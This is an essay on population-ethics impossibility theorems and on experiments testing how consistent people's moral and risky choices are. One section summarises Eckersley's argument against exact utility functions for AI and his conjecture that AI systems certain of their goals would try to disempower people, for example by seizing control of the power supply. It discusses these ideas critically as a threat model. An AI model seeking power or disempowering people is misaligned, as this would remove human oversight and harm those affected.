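This shows that nobody can keep all six principles along with completeness and transitivity, but it does not show which to drop. A coherent ranking is still possible. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, is coherent and satisfies every principle on the list except the ban on the repugnant conclusion. It breaks the chain by ranking Crowded above Modest.

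Other theories reject different steps in the chain. Ranking populations by average welfare puts Marred far above Unequal, which is the sadistic conclusion. It also implies that a world with one person in constant torture is worse than a world with millions of people tortured very slightly less. Giving absolute priority to the worst off puts Modest above Marred, however many very happy people Marred contains. The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a theory that gives full weight to the happiest person's welfare and steadily less to each less happy person. It puts Unequal above Flat, and Sider rejected it because it favoured inequality.

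The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed that a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some critical level. If that level is 25, each life counts for its welfare minus 25, so A is worth 7,500, A+ 6,000 and B 7,000. This ranking matches the intuition that A is better than B and B better than A+, and it blocks the argument that leads from A to Z. But the hundred extra people in A+ count for −1,500, while ten people in torment at −50 would count for only −750, so adding the ten would be better than adding the hundred.

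These results do not show that we should abandon moral theory. Arrhenius thought that his theorem cast doubt on the search for a theory that fits our considered beliefs, but this goes further than his proof does, because someone who rejects one of the six principles has a consistent set of beliefs again. She has given up a principle that seemed obviously true, but if it was false, she has corrected a mistake.

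### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Philosophers such as Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer think the ban on the repugnant conclusion is the principle to give up. They argue that our reaction to Z is unreliable because people can't picture the difference between a billion lives and a trillion, are bad at adding up many small goods, and may imagine a life "barely worth living" as miserable when by definition it is good for the person living it. Tännsjö also suggests that such a life may not differ much from a normal privileged life today. In *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Petersen objects that this relies on a controversial claim about how little most privileged people's lives are worth. The argument about large numbers is stronger because it doesn't depend on that claim.

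*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö, Broome and Gustafsson. They agree that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that many plausible principles lead to the conclusion, but that this is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent. A theory's other properties also matter, in their view, and may be decisive.

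The signatories don't endorse the repugnant conclusion, and they disagree about why implying it shouldn't be enough to reject a theory. Some distrust the intuition against it. Others read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion, or note that Z may never be a real option, in which case theories that imply the conclusion may agree in practice with theories that avoid it. Still others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning. The signatories quote Parfit, who late in his career called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. But his point applies equally to arguments for the sadistic conclusion, so it isn't enough to decide which principle to drop.

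Accepting the repugnant conclusion doesn't avoid the theorems either. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) replaced the ban on that conclusion with a weaker and more convincing condition and still derived a contradiction. Even someone who accepts the conclusion must therefore give up another conviction.

### Denying that "better than" is transitive

Parfit hoped to block this series of moves by appealing to quality. He argued that the world loses Mozart's music in the move from A to B, Haydn's in the next move and Venice in the one after that, and that no amount of muzak and potatoes can make up for these losses. But we can arrange days of life in a long series, from wonderful to drab, in which each is only slightly worse than the last. Arrhenius has shown that if enough wonderful days are better than any number of drab ones, then somewhere in the series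 some number of one kind of day is better than any number of the next, slightly worse kind.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin drew a more radical lesson from series like this one. In *Hedonic Value*, Rachels (1998) argued that "better than" is not always transitive when applied to experiences. One of his examples, quoted in Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, starts with a year of excruciating agony. The next option is a hundred years of slightly milder pain, then ten thousand years of pain slightly milder than that, and so on to 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each option seems worse than the one before, yet the first seems worse than the last.

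Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, puts a similar case to his audiences. He estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked would choose a pain over one that is slightly less intense but lasts several times as long. He also estimates that over 95% would choose a very long life with sixteen mosquito bites a month over one with fifteen a month and two years of torture. These estimates come from shows of hands after his lectures. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, discusses Temkin's parallel cases about helping different people, and says the only relevant study he knows of found that just a minority held both of the views that generate the cycle.

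As in the example of the three cars, Temkin's explanation is that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. The inequality in A+ seems harmless when A+ is compared with A, because it results only from adding people, but it counts against A+ when the comparison is with B, where the same number of people have more welfare in total and share it equally.

For years Temkin concluded from this that "better than" is not transitive. He now thinks he claimed too much, and that transitivity is one of several premises that can't all be true. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who lets one fall, can't bear to lose it, and catches it by letting go of another.

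Denying transitivity brings back the charity director's troubles with circular preferences, and Voorhoeve argues that the cases don't require us to deny it. Suppose we can cure one young person of a fatal illness, ten thousand people of a considerable impairment, or several billion of a very slight one. On one moral view he describes, a very slight impairment has no claim on us when we could save a life instead, but it does when the alternative is curing the considerable impairment. Curing the billions is then a different option in the two comparisons, and once we describe it that way, the preferences are no longer circular. Defenders of money-pump arguments have to guard against this kind of redescription, but here it comes from a moral view and not from a wish to escape the axioms.

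Dropping transitivity might not resolve the original paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrhenius has restated it in terms of what a person ought to choose, without using transitivity. The result is a situation in which every available act is wrong.

### Leaving some worlds unranked

The proof also fails without completeness. If there is no fact about whether A+ is better than A, then A+ is no worse than A, but it doesn't follow that A+ is at least as good.

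One way to get such gaps is to make the critical level vague, as John Broome does. Suppose it lies somewhere from 5 to 25, and one world is better than another only if it does better at every level in that range.

| World | Value if the level is 5 | Value if the level is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9,500 | 7,500 |
| A+ | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| B | 11,000 | 7,000 |

B is better than A+, but neither is better or worse than A. The world of 51,200 people at about 1 is definitely worse than A, because all those lives fall below even the lowest possible level. This keeps nearly everything people wanted to say, except that B is worse than A.

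But wherever the level lies in that range, it is better to add one person in torment at −50 than a hundred people at 1, because the one counts for −75 at worst and the hundred count for −400 or less. Extending the range down to 0 removes this result, but with the level at 0 the huge population has more value than A, so we can no longer say that A is better.

Arrhenius doubts that gaps in the ranking are a satisfactory solution. He grants that they make sense when welfare competes with another value, such as liberty, and nothing settles how to weigh one against the other, but in these examples only welfare differs. If we can compare one person's welfare with another's, he sees no clear reason why a very happy population and a barely happy one should be impossible to rank. However, vagueness about when a life improves the world seems to be the right kind of reason, since it concerns only welfare.

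### Should an AI have an exact utility function?

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley uses these theorems in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) to argue that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict mathematical sense. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it must violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions. A system trained on human judgements has the same problem if it learns a complete ranking. The people who supply the judgements have the same conflicting convictions, and will reveal them when they compare options two at a time.

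He proposes two kinds of uncertain objective. One is a ranking with gaps, and he proves that a single gap is never enough to resolve a cycle. With the three worlds, for example, if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, so there can be no gap between them. At least two of the judgements in a cycle must be dropped, as they were when the critical level was vague.

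The other is a set of complete rankings, each with a probability of being correct. Every complete ranking gets at least one of the three judgements about A, A+ and B wrong. The probabilities that each judgement is wrong must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be a third or more. In general, for a cycle of n judgements,

largest probability of error ≥ 1/n.

A system that is more confident than this in all n judgements has probabilities that don't fit any set of rankings.

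Eckersley admits it isn't clear how a system with gaps should act. It could do nothing, ask a person, pick at random or look for a better option, but he considers none of these ideal. Probabilities give the system more information, but the obvious way to use them is to multiply each ranking's values by its probability and add up the results. That produces one exact ranking, so the theorem applies again, and Eckersley himself says this doesn't escape the impossibility results. The system therefore has to leave some of its uncertainty unresolved, for instance by choosing at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. He argues that its mistakes will then at least not always sacrifice the same value. But a hospital using such a system could give two identical patients different answers, giving up consistent application to avoid choosing a principle.

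Eckersley's argument also needs the premise that nobody is yet entitled to say which condition is false, and no theorem proves that premise. If the repugnant conclusion is acceptable, a utility function that implies it may be the right one. He replies that building in an answer would be irresponsible while experts and the public disagree. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it rests on the disagreement and would be equally strong without Arrhenius's proofs.

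He ends by conjecturing that powerful AI systems certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others. He also conjectures that those with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of goals. He offers no proof, but supports the link between certainty and disempowering others by noting that totalitarian movements have often been morally certain. The second conjecture is more doubtful, because a system could be unsure whether A is better than B and still be quite sure that it would need to control the power supply to bring about either.

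## How consistent people's moral judgements are

Most moral judgements are less settled than the convictions that the impossibility theorems start from, which people keep after years of thought. Many people reverse a verdict within a week for no reason they can name, and many judge a case differently depending on which case they have just read, though only some of these shifts are mistakes. Yet most people can make twenty-one related trade-offs in a row without contradicting themselves.

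### The same case a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas and to judge them again six to eight days later. In each dilemma, someone can save five people by causing one death. One was the footbridge case. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient for their organs, and in a third, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. For the second round, the researchers changed only the characters' names, so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

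The average correlation between the two rounds was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly and 0 that they didn't predict them at all. Between rounds, 49% of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, meaning that one week the person thought the agent should act and the other week thought the agent should not. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. The remaining changes, about a quarter of all ratings, were only in how strongly people felt.

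People were most consistent on the surgeon dilemma, where 8% of ratings crossed the midpoint, and least consistent on the gas dilemma, where 20% did. Nearly half of the participants (46%) never crossed the midpoint on any dilemma, and most of the others did so on only one or two. The instability therefore came from many people wavering occasionally rather than a few people wavering often.

Someone who moves from 3 to 5 on this scale has crossed the midpoint but may be undecided. Indecision can't explain most of the reversals, because the average reversal covered 3.56 points, more than half the scale.

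It isn't a failing to change a moral judgement after thinking of something new. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round to test whether this explained the changes in their ratings. A change that someone makes for a reason should usually last, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Their odds were about three times as high as other people's, and about five times as high for reversals. People who scored well on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were not noticeably more likely to change their ratings. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

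The researchers admit that this evidence isn't conclusive, since people are often wrong about why they changed their minds. The third round is stronger evidence than the self-reports because it doesn't rely on memory, though someone still thinking through a dilemma might reasonably change their mind twice.

Careless answers could explain some of the changes. The participants earned a dollar a round, and people may think harder about a real death than an imaginary one. But judgements about dilemmas are not unusually unstable. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared them with judgements about general moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. A separate group of 127 people had rated such statements twice, two and a half years apart. Depending on the topic, between 44% and 51% of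 their ratings changed, and between 13% and 20% crossed the midpoint of the scale.

So answers changed about as much over a week as over two and a half years. The comparison is rough because the people and questions were different, but if people's values were drifting, their answers should have changed much more over the longer gap. People seem instead to have fairly settled views and give answers that vary around them, so any single answer is weak evidence of what a person thinks. Psychologists sometimes use one dilemma to classify people as utilitarians, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that about one person in seven would get a different label a week later.

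### Which case comes first

An order effect occurs when the sequence in which people judge cases changes their verdicts. In the trolley cases, people who have just judged the footbridge case approve less often of turning the trolley, but judging the switch case first doesn't change their views on pushing the man. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, describe an explanation by the psychologists Wiegmann and Waldmann. On their account, the footbridge case is clear because nobody can save the five without killing the man, while the switch case is slightly uncertain because the trolley might stop after it turns. People's firm verdict on the clear case carries over to the uncertain one.

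*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) looked for the same effect in law. In its first study, 199 members of the public imagined they were judges. A patient wanted to end his life in hospital so that surgeons could give his organs to two people who would otherwise die, and he and the hospital asked the court whether this would be lawful. He had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other.

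In the second study, about 200 people acted as jurors in two murder trials. In both, three shipwrecked sailors were starving in a lifeboat, and two of them killed and ate the third. In the captain's case, the three had agreed to draw lots and the captain lost. In the apprentice's case, the captain and the mate secretly picked the apprentice and killed him after he fell asleep. The jurors had to decide whether a reasonable person might have done the same.

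| Case | Verdict | When judged first | When judged second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with multiple sclerosis | Request granted | 62% | 39% |
| Patient with depression | Request granted | 21% | 9% |
| Captain who lost the draw | Killers guilty | 37% | 48% |
| Apprentice | Killers guilty | 71% | 82% |

Most people would let the patient with multiple sclerosis go ahead if they judged him first, but most would refuse him if they had just considered the patient with depression. The change in verdicts about the captain could easily be due to chance. The change in verdicts about the apprentice was borderline significant, but people also rated his killers' defence as much less reasonable after reading about the captain (36 out of 100, down from 52). When Troop and Lagnado repeated the apprentice's trial with new jurors, the share of guilty verdicts rose from 71% to 92%.

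A court that followed precedent could turn such an accident into law. If the patient with depression happened to come first, later patients with multiple sclerosis might lose a right that they would have gained had the cases arrived the other way round. (These were laypeople, though, and an experienced judge might be harder to sway.)

One popular explanation of order effects is that people want to look consistent, so they make their second verdict resemble their first. That fits the two patients but not the sailors, because people judged the apprentice's killers more harshly after reading the captain's case, in which they had tended to acquit. Perhaps reading that the sailors in the captain's case drew lots made people realise that the apprentice's killers could have done so too.

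If so, the order effect is not much of a problem, because the jurors who judged the apprentice second were better informed, and those who judged him first might have wanted to change their verdict after reading about the captain. Troop and Lagnado tested this idea by having a prosecutor tell some jurors, in neutral terms, that drawing lots would have been fairer. Of these jurors, 75% voted guilty, barely more than the 71% among jurors who weren't told. The information alone does not seem to explain the order effect, though judging a whole case may make the point more vividly than a lawyer's sentence can.

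Philosophers provide a better test, because they already know the standard cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups scenarios about means and side effects, doing and allowing harm, and whether luck in how an act turns out affects how wrong it was. The order of the scenarios affected all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

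In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), the same two researchers also tested for framing effects, in which people's verdicts change when the same facts are described differently. For example, if a disease threatens 600 people, a programme that will save 200 of them is also one under which 400 will die, but the first description sounds better. Both the order of the cases and their framing substantially affected philosophers' verdicts, and philosophers were no less prone to these effects than other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to think of other variants of the case or other ways to describe it didn't help. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, familiarity with the cases and self-declared expertise didn't help either, and later studies have confirmed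 the findings.

A philosopher who has taught the trolley cases for years is unlikely to learn something new from reading one of them before the other. The shift in which principles the philosophers accepted is even harder to justify, because they had all read the same scenarios, just in a different order, by the time they were asked about principles.

Some order effects are tiny. Leloup and colleagues had 37 students read short stories and assign the main character between zero and six punishment tokens. In one story, Steve puts a heavy box on a shelf above Nathan, expecting the shelf to break. Across all the stories with a harmful intention, students assigned an average of 3.86 tokens when they learned the intention last and 3.74 when they learned the outcome last. Whether the character meant harm made a difference of almost three tokens, so the students were responding much more to what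 the characters did and thought than to the order of the sentences.

### A case on its own and beside another

Courts normally decide one case at a time. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) proposed testing whether verdicts that each seem sensible alone still seem sensible together. They recruited 1,035 jury-eligible Texans and asked many of them to set punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation as a punishment. The defendant was always a large company that had already paid $500,000 in compensation.

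Each person first judged one case alone, such as one in which a childproof cap failed and a child ended up in hospital. The person then opened a second envelope containing a different kind of case, such as a financial one in which a company repainted used cars and sold them as new. They said which defendant deserved more punishment and set an award for the second case. Half the time the financial case came first.

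The median award for a physical injury was $1 million when people judged the case alone and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Awards for financial harm did not change significantly. Comparing cases similarly affected how severe people thought the punishment should be and how much they said they would give to good causes. For example, they offered more for detecting skin cancer in farm workers if they had just considered a fund to protect dolphins.

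The researchers' explanation is that people compare a case with others of its kind. Most of us would call an eagle large and a cabin small without believing that eagles are bigger than cabins, because we mean large for a bird and small for a building. In the same way, a serious fraud seems outrageous by the standards of frauds, and a moderate injury seems moderate by the standards of injuries. People notice that the injury put a child in hospital only when they see the two cases side by side. Adjectives normally depend on comparison in this way, but a dollar amount is supposed to mean the same thing in every case.

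Sunstein and colleagues concluded that people who judge cases separately produce a pattern of verdicts they would reject if they saw the verdicts together. They inferred this from the higher awards and did not ask anyone to approve or reject a full set of verdicts.

They identified a second source of disorder. People largely agree on how to rank personal injury cases by how much punishment they deserve, but have no shared sense of how many dollars a given amount of outrage is worth. Mock juries given the same case sometimes set awards that differed by a factor of a hundred. The legal scholar Mark Kelman objected that disagreement between people is not incoherence in any one person's judgement. He is right, although the amount a company has to pay can still depend heavily on which jury hears its case.

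In *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, Kelman objected mainly to the first finding. He accepted that people judge an event differently depending on what they compare it with, but denied that this makes them irrational. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he wrote, people who would normally have been upset that their child had cheated at school felt it was nothing by comparison. Kelman considered this wide perspective a kind of temporary madness. A parent who measured everything against the worst thing in the world would be a bad parent, and it isn't obvious how wide a perspective is best.

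In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002), Sunstein and colleagues replied that they had never called such judgements irrational or said that the widest view was always best. They had claimed only that most people, in most conditions, trust their judgement more when they can see more. They agreed that treating cases alike is one value among several, and that an incoherent system could be better than a coherent one that was biased throughout. Their original article had described incoherence as "unacceptable, even scandalous". They now said that they were "not exactly outraged", though they still thought it could be a real injustice.

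Kelman's example works because it is about feelings, and a father's anger doesn't have to be in proportion to everything else that happened that year. But a court takes money from one company and not from another, and the second company's victims can reasonably ask why their injuries counted for less. On that point Sunstein and colleagues have the better argument. Data on real awards, analysed by three other legal scholars, also give them some support. Relative to compensation, juries' punitive awards were about as large for bodily injuries as for other harms, whereas judges' were larger for bodily injuries. Judges see many kinds of case, so they may compare across them, although Sunstein and colleagues knew of no direct evidence that they do.

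People chose $2.25 million when they compared the case with a fraud, but they might choose less if they compared it with a massacre, so it isn't necessarily the right award. Nobody can consider every case, so the award may always depend on which ones people see. Sunstein and colleagues opposed showing juries cases of other kinds, partly because a lawyer could easily pick one that would raise or lower the award.

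### Twenty-one versions of a war

People's judgements were rather inconsistent in the experiments described so far, but they were much more consistent in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), by Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues. The researchers asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. If it bombs no civilians, six million soldiers will die. If it kills four million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also choose an option in between, with every four civilian deaths saving about six soldiers. Each person judged 21 versions of this war with different numbers at stake.

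The researchers then applied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which economists use to test whether a series of choices could all have come from maximising one well-behaved utility function. The test assumes that more of either good is better, which here means sparing more civilians and saving more soldiers. Choosing one option when another was available counts as judging the chosen option at least as good.

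Suppose a participant faces two of these wars. Write (1, 3) for sparing one million civilians and saving three million soldiers.

- In the first war she can choose (2, 0), (1, 3) or (0, 6), and she chooses (1, 3).
- In the second she can choose (4, 0), (3, 1.25), (2, 2.5), (1, 3.75) or (0, 5), and she chooses (0, 5).

Her first choice implies that (1, 3) is at least as good as (0, 6), which is better than (0, 5) because it saves another million soldiers. So (1, 3) is better than (0, 5). But her second choice implies that (0, 5) is at least as good as (1, 3.75), which is better than (1, 3). So (0, 5) is also better than (1, 3). Her choices run in a circle:

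(1, 3) ≽ (0, 6) ≻ (0, 5) ≽ (1, 3.75) ≻ (1, 3).

In plainer terms, she gave up three million soldiers to spare a million civilians, and then refused to give up one and a quarter million soldiers to do the same. No utility function that values both groups could produce both choices. (The study rounded all figures to whole millions.)

Over 21 wars, a person can commit up to 152 violations of this kind. Most real participants committed none. Simulated participants who answered at random committed a median of 61. The researchers also simulated participants by drawing each war's answer separately from those real people had given, and these committed a median of 45. Each real participant judged the 21 wars under two descriptions. In one, neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war. In the other, either the civilians supported it or the soldiers had volunteered.

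| Description of the war | No violations, everyone | No violations, those who compromised | Weight on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group willing | 71% | 59% | 0.61 |
| Civilians supported it | 77% | 64% | 0.49 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 78% | 58% | 0.80 |

People who always spare every civilian, or always save every soldier, cannot violate GARP, so they raise the figures for everyone. The third column is a harder test because it covers only people who chose something in between at least once. Most of them had no violations either. When the researchers took people with no violations in the first description and changed one of their 21 answers at random, only 39% still had none.

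Guzmán and colleagues argue that nobody could have been this consistent through conscious reasoning, since a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between options. They credit a mental system that weighs values unconsciously, and say that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy GARP. However, always picking the option exactly halfway between the extremes would satisfy it. That option has the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, so someone following the rule maximises a utility function without weighing anything. The study did not always offer a halfway option, and the rule can't describe people in general, because they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But it shows that a person can satisfy GARP without checking any earlier answer, so the number of comparisons is weak evidence of how people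 did it.

The last column of the table comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to the average answers. With c million civilians spared and s million soldiers saved, it is approximately

rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where α is the weight on civilians. The square roots mean that each further million matters a little less than the one before, which makes compromises attractive. With four million civilians and six million soldiers at risk, the formula favours sparing about 2.0 million civilians if neither group was willing, 2.9 million if the soldiers volunteered, and 1.6 million if the civilians supported the war.

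People therefore changed their answers in a sensible direction when they learned who had consented. This pattern appeared in individuals' answers as well as in the average, with 69% of participants never sparing more members of a group when it was willing than when it wasn't.

### Which of the shifts are mistakes

These results are compatible with those that show less consistency. Participants in the war study answered all the questions in one sitting of about fifteen minutes, and only the numbers changed within each set of 21 wars. When the description changed, 78% of people changed some of their answers, and about half of those who did had no violations under either description. So a person can apply one set of weights consistently under one description and a different set under the next, like the doctor who switched from ranking patients by age to ranking them by need.

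If people work out the weights afresh each time, the neighbouring case or their mood that day could easily affect the result. A dilemma with only two options would then exaggerate the effect, because a slight change in the weights can reverse a person's answer, whereas in the war it would move her answer by a million lives or so. This exaggeration probably doesn't explain all the reversals, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong let people say how strongly they felt, and the typical reversal was still large. Either the weights changed a lot in a week or some people weren't paying much attention.

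Some of the shifts are mistakes on anyone's view. A person who thinks that the visitor should divert the gas, and a week later thinks that the visitor shouldn't, without having learned or thought of anything new, was wrong at least once. This is true even if they believe that neither choice is better, because the scale included that answer. It is also a mistake to punish Steve more because of which sentence came last, or to prefer a health programme because the same outcome is described as lives saved rather than deaths. (A reader who takes "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200" is responding to different facts, and has not made this mistake.) The philosophers whose principles depended on the order of the scenarios also made a mistake, since they had all read the same ones.

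Other shifts are not mistakes, or are mistakes only if some disputed claim is true. Most people think it matters morally whether someone volunteered for a war, so a person who changes her answer because of it is treating different cases differently. A juror who learns from one trial what to look for in the next has improved. Kelman and Sunstein disagreed about how wide a view a jury should take, and the answer determines whether the Texans erred in awarding $1 million for an injury they would later have valued at $2.25 million.

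Some people would not count even a violation of GARP as a mistake. The participant who chose (1, 3) in one war and (0, 5) in the other may have had a preferential gap both times. If so, choosing (1, 3) shows only that she didn't think (0, 6) was better, and her choices are no longer circular. Someone who doubts transitivity, as Temkin does, could also refuse to link the comparisons. Neither defence explains why she treated a million civilians as worth three million soldiers in the first war but less than half as many in the second.

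## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Suppose someone showed the participant in the war study that her choices in the two wars formed a cycle. If she changed one of her answers, it would be fair to call the original answer a mistake by her own standards. If she understood the conflict and kept both answers, perhaps she doesn't accept the condition she broke. Researchers have run this test since the 1960s, but nearly always with gambles for small sums of money, so most of the evidence is about how people treat the axioms when nothing moral is at stake.

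In 1952, around the time of a conference in Paris, Maurice Allais tried his gambles on the American statistician Leonard Savage, who had built a theory on these axioms and was one of the first people to face the test. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage's answers went against his own theory, and that he then convinced himself he had made an error. Allais thought such answers could be perfectly rational. Mongin (2019) reads him as holding that rational people choose by general rules they are prepared to answer for, and don't change their minds even when an opponent argues with them. On that view, if people still violate the independence axiom after hearing the case for it, their choices are evidence against the axiom.

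Whether people change their answers after being shown an inconsistency doesn't prove much by itself. They may change an answer because they think the experimenter wants them to, or keep one because they are tired or haven't understood the objection.

### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon published an experiment in which business people chose between gambles like Allais's. They then read two written answers, supposedly from other participants, one defending independence and the other the appeal of a sure gain. Afterwards MacCrimmon interviewed them, and their choices moved towards independence. But an interviewer who explains an argument may also pressure people to accept it.

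In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Before choosing again, each of their 29 participants read an argument against their first choices. Those who had followed the independence axiom read a defence of Allais's pattern, which violates it, and those who had violated the axiom read a defence of it. In the second round, 17 of the 29 chose Allais's pattern.

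Slovic and Tversky then reversed the procedure with new participants, who rated the two arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but most then chose as independence requires. According to Mongin, Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile the two experiments and drew no conclusion from them.

The first experiment was small and its gambles were imaginary. Two economists later repeated it with 147 people and real payments, and found that arguments persuaded people in both directions. Of the 60 people who had broken the independence axiom, 32 obeyed it after reading an argument for it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading an argument for that pattern. The number of people breaking the axiom barely changed. If people change their choices to match the last argument they read, a single change shows little about which rule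 they accept.

### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing people's choices with rules they had accepted themselves. They asked 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted certain rules to determine their choices. Coloured circles stood for gambles that the participants had not yet seen. For instance, if someone accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, their choice between A and C would automatically be A. If they declined the rule, they would make that choice themselves.

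Participants next made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Whenever a participant broke a rule they had accepted, the screen showed the rule and the conflicting choices side by side. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each of the six rules. Accepting a rule made no detectable difference to how people chose. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24% of the time, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers recorded 468 conflicts.

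| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Choose the same way every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Whatever you pick from three options, pick it again when one of the others is gone | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
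| Branch independence | Don't switch when the part that two gambles share is replaced | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Don't switch when both gambles are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Pick the gamble with the better chance of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices and still broke the rule, or changed their choices and dropped it as well.)

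The charity director broke the second rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, when she picked the coast from three plans but preferred the island to the coast when those were the only two. Most people who broke this rule or transitivity changed their choices to follow it. People who broke independence or dominance most often left the conflict alone.

Some people will follow any rule an experimenter gives them. To find out how many, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks C over A for people who chose A over B and B over C. Only about 11% of participants accepted these. When people found that they had broken an opposite rule they had accepted, they were more likely to drop the rule (35%) than to change their choices to fit it (20%). With the sensible rules, people were more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule, so most were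 not simply obeying.

When the researchers repeated the comparison online with 500 people, however, they found no difference between independence and its opposite. Participants who broke either rule after accepting it changed their choices to fit in 31% of cases. The researchers suggest that the people who accept an absurd rule are those who understood least. That is probably right, but the equal rates make it hard to claim that people revise their choices out of respect for independence. People with above-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%). Those with below-average scores changed their choices more often (36%) than they dropped independence (17%).

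People can also revise a choice that wasn't a mistake. One participant said afterwards that the choices that broke the rule were the ones "that troubled me most", and that all of those choices had gone back to what the rule would pick. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles, or has a preferential gap between them, can let a rule decide even if their first choice wasn't wrong.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people that tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Their explanation is that some rules are so complicated that people don't recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

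That explanation fits independence and dominance, which involve mixtures or whole ranges of prizes. It fits stability poorly, because choosing the same way twice is a very simple rule, and people fixed 79% of those conflicts. The lack of evidence on stability may not mean much, because the original data contain only seven violations of the opposite rule for comparison. The result for transitivity is also less secure than the one for irrelevant alternatives, because it rests on the original 41 conflicts, not the new experiment.

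### An experiment that came out the other way

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) used the same three stages and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested 237 people in Bonn on four rules: transitivity, dominance, branch independence, and a rule that gambles offering the same chances of the same prizes should be treated alike. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person ended up not accepting the rule and still breaking it.

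Each participant had four rules, giving 948 cases in total. Participants did not break the rule in 59% of cases, and another 16% were hard to interpret. Of the remaining quarter, about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes. Among violations of transitivity, 73% were intentional.

The researchers deliberately chose gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. In one set, a single random draw decides what every gamble pays, so people can find out what they would have won by choosing differently.

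| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Second | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Third | €9 | €9 | €9 |

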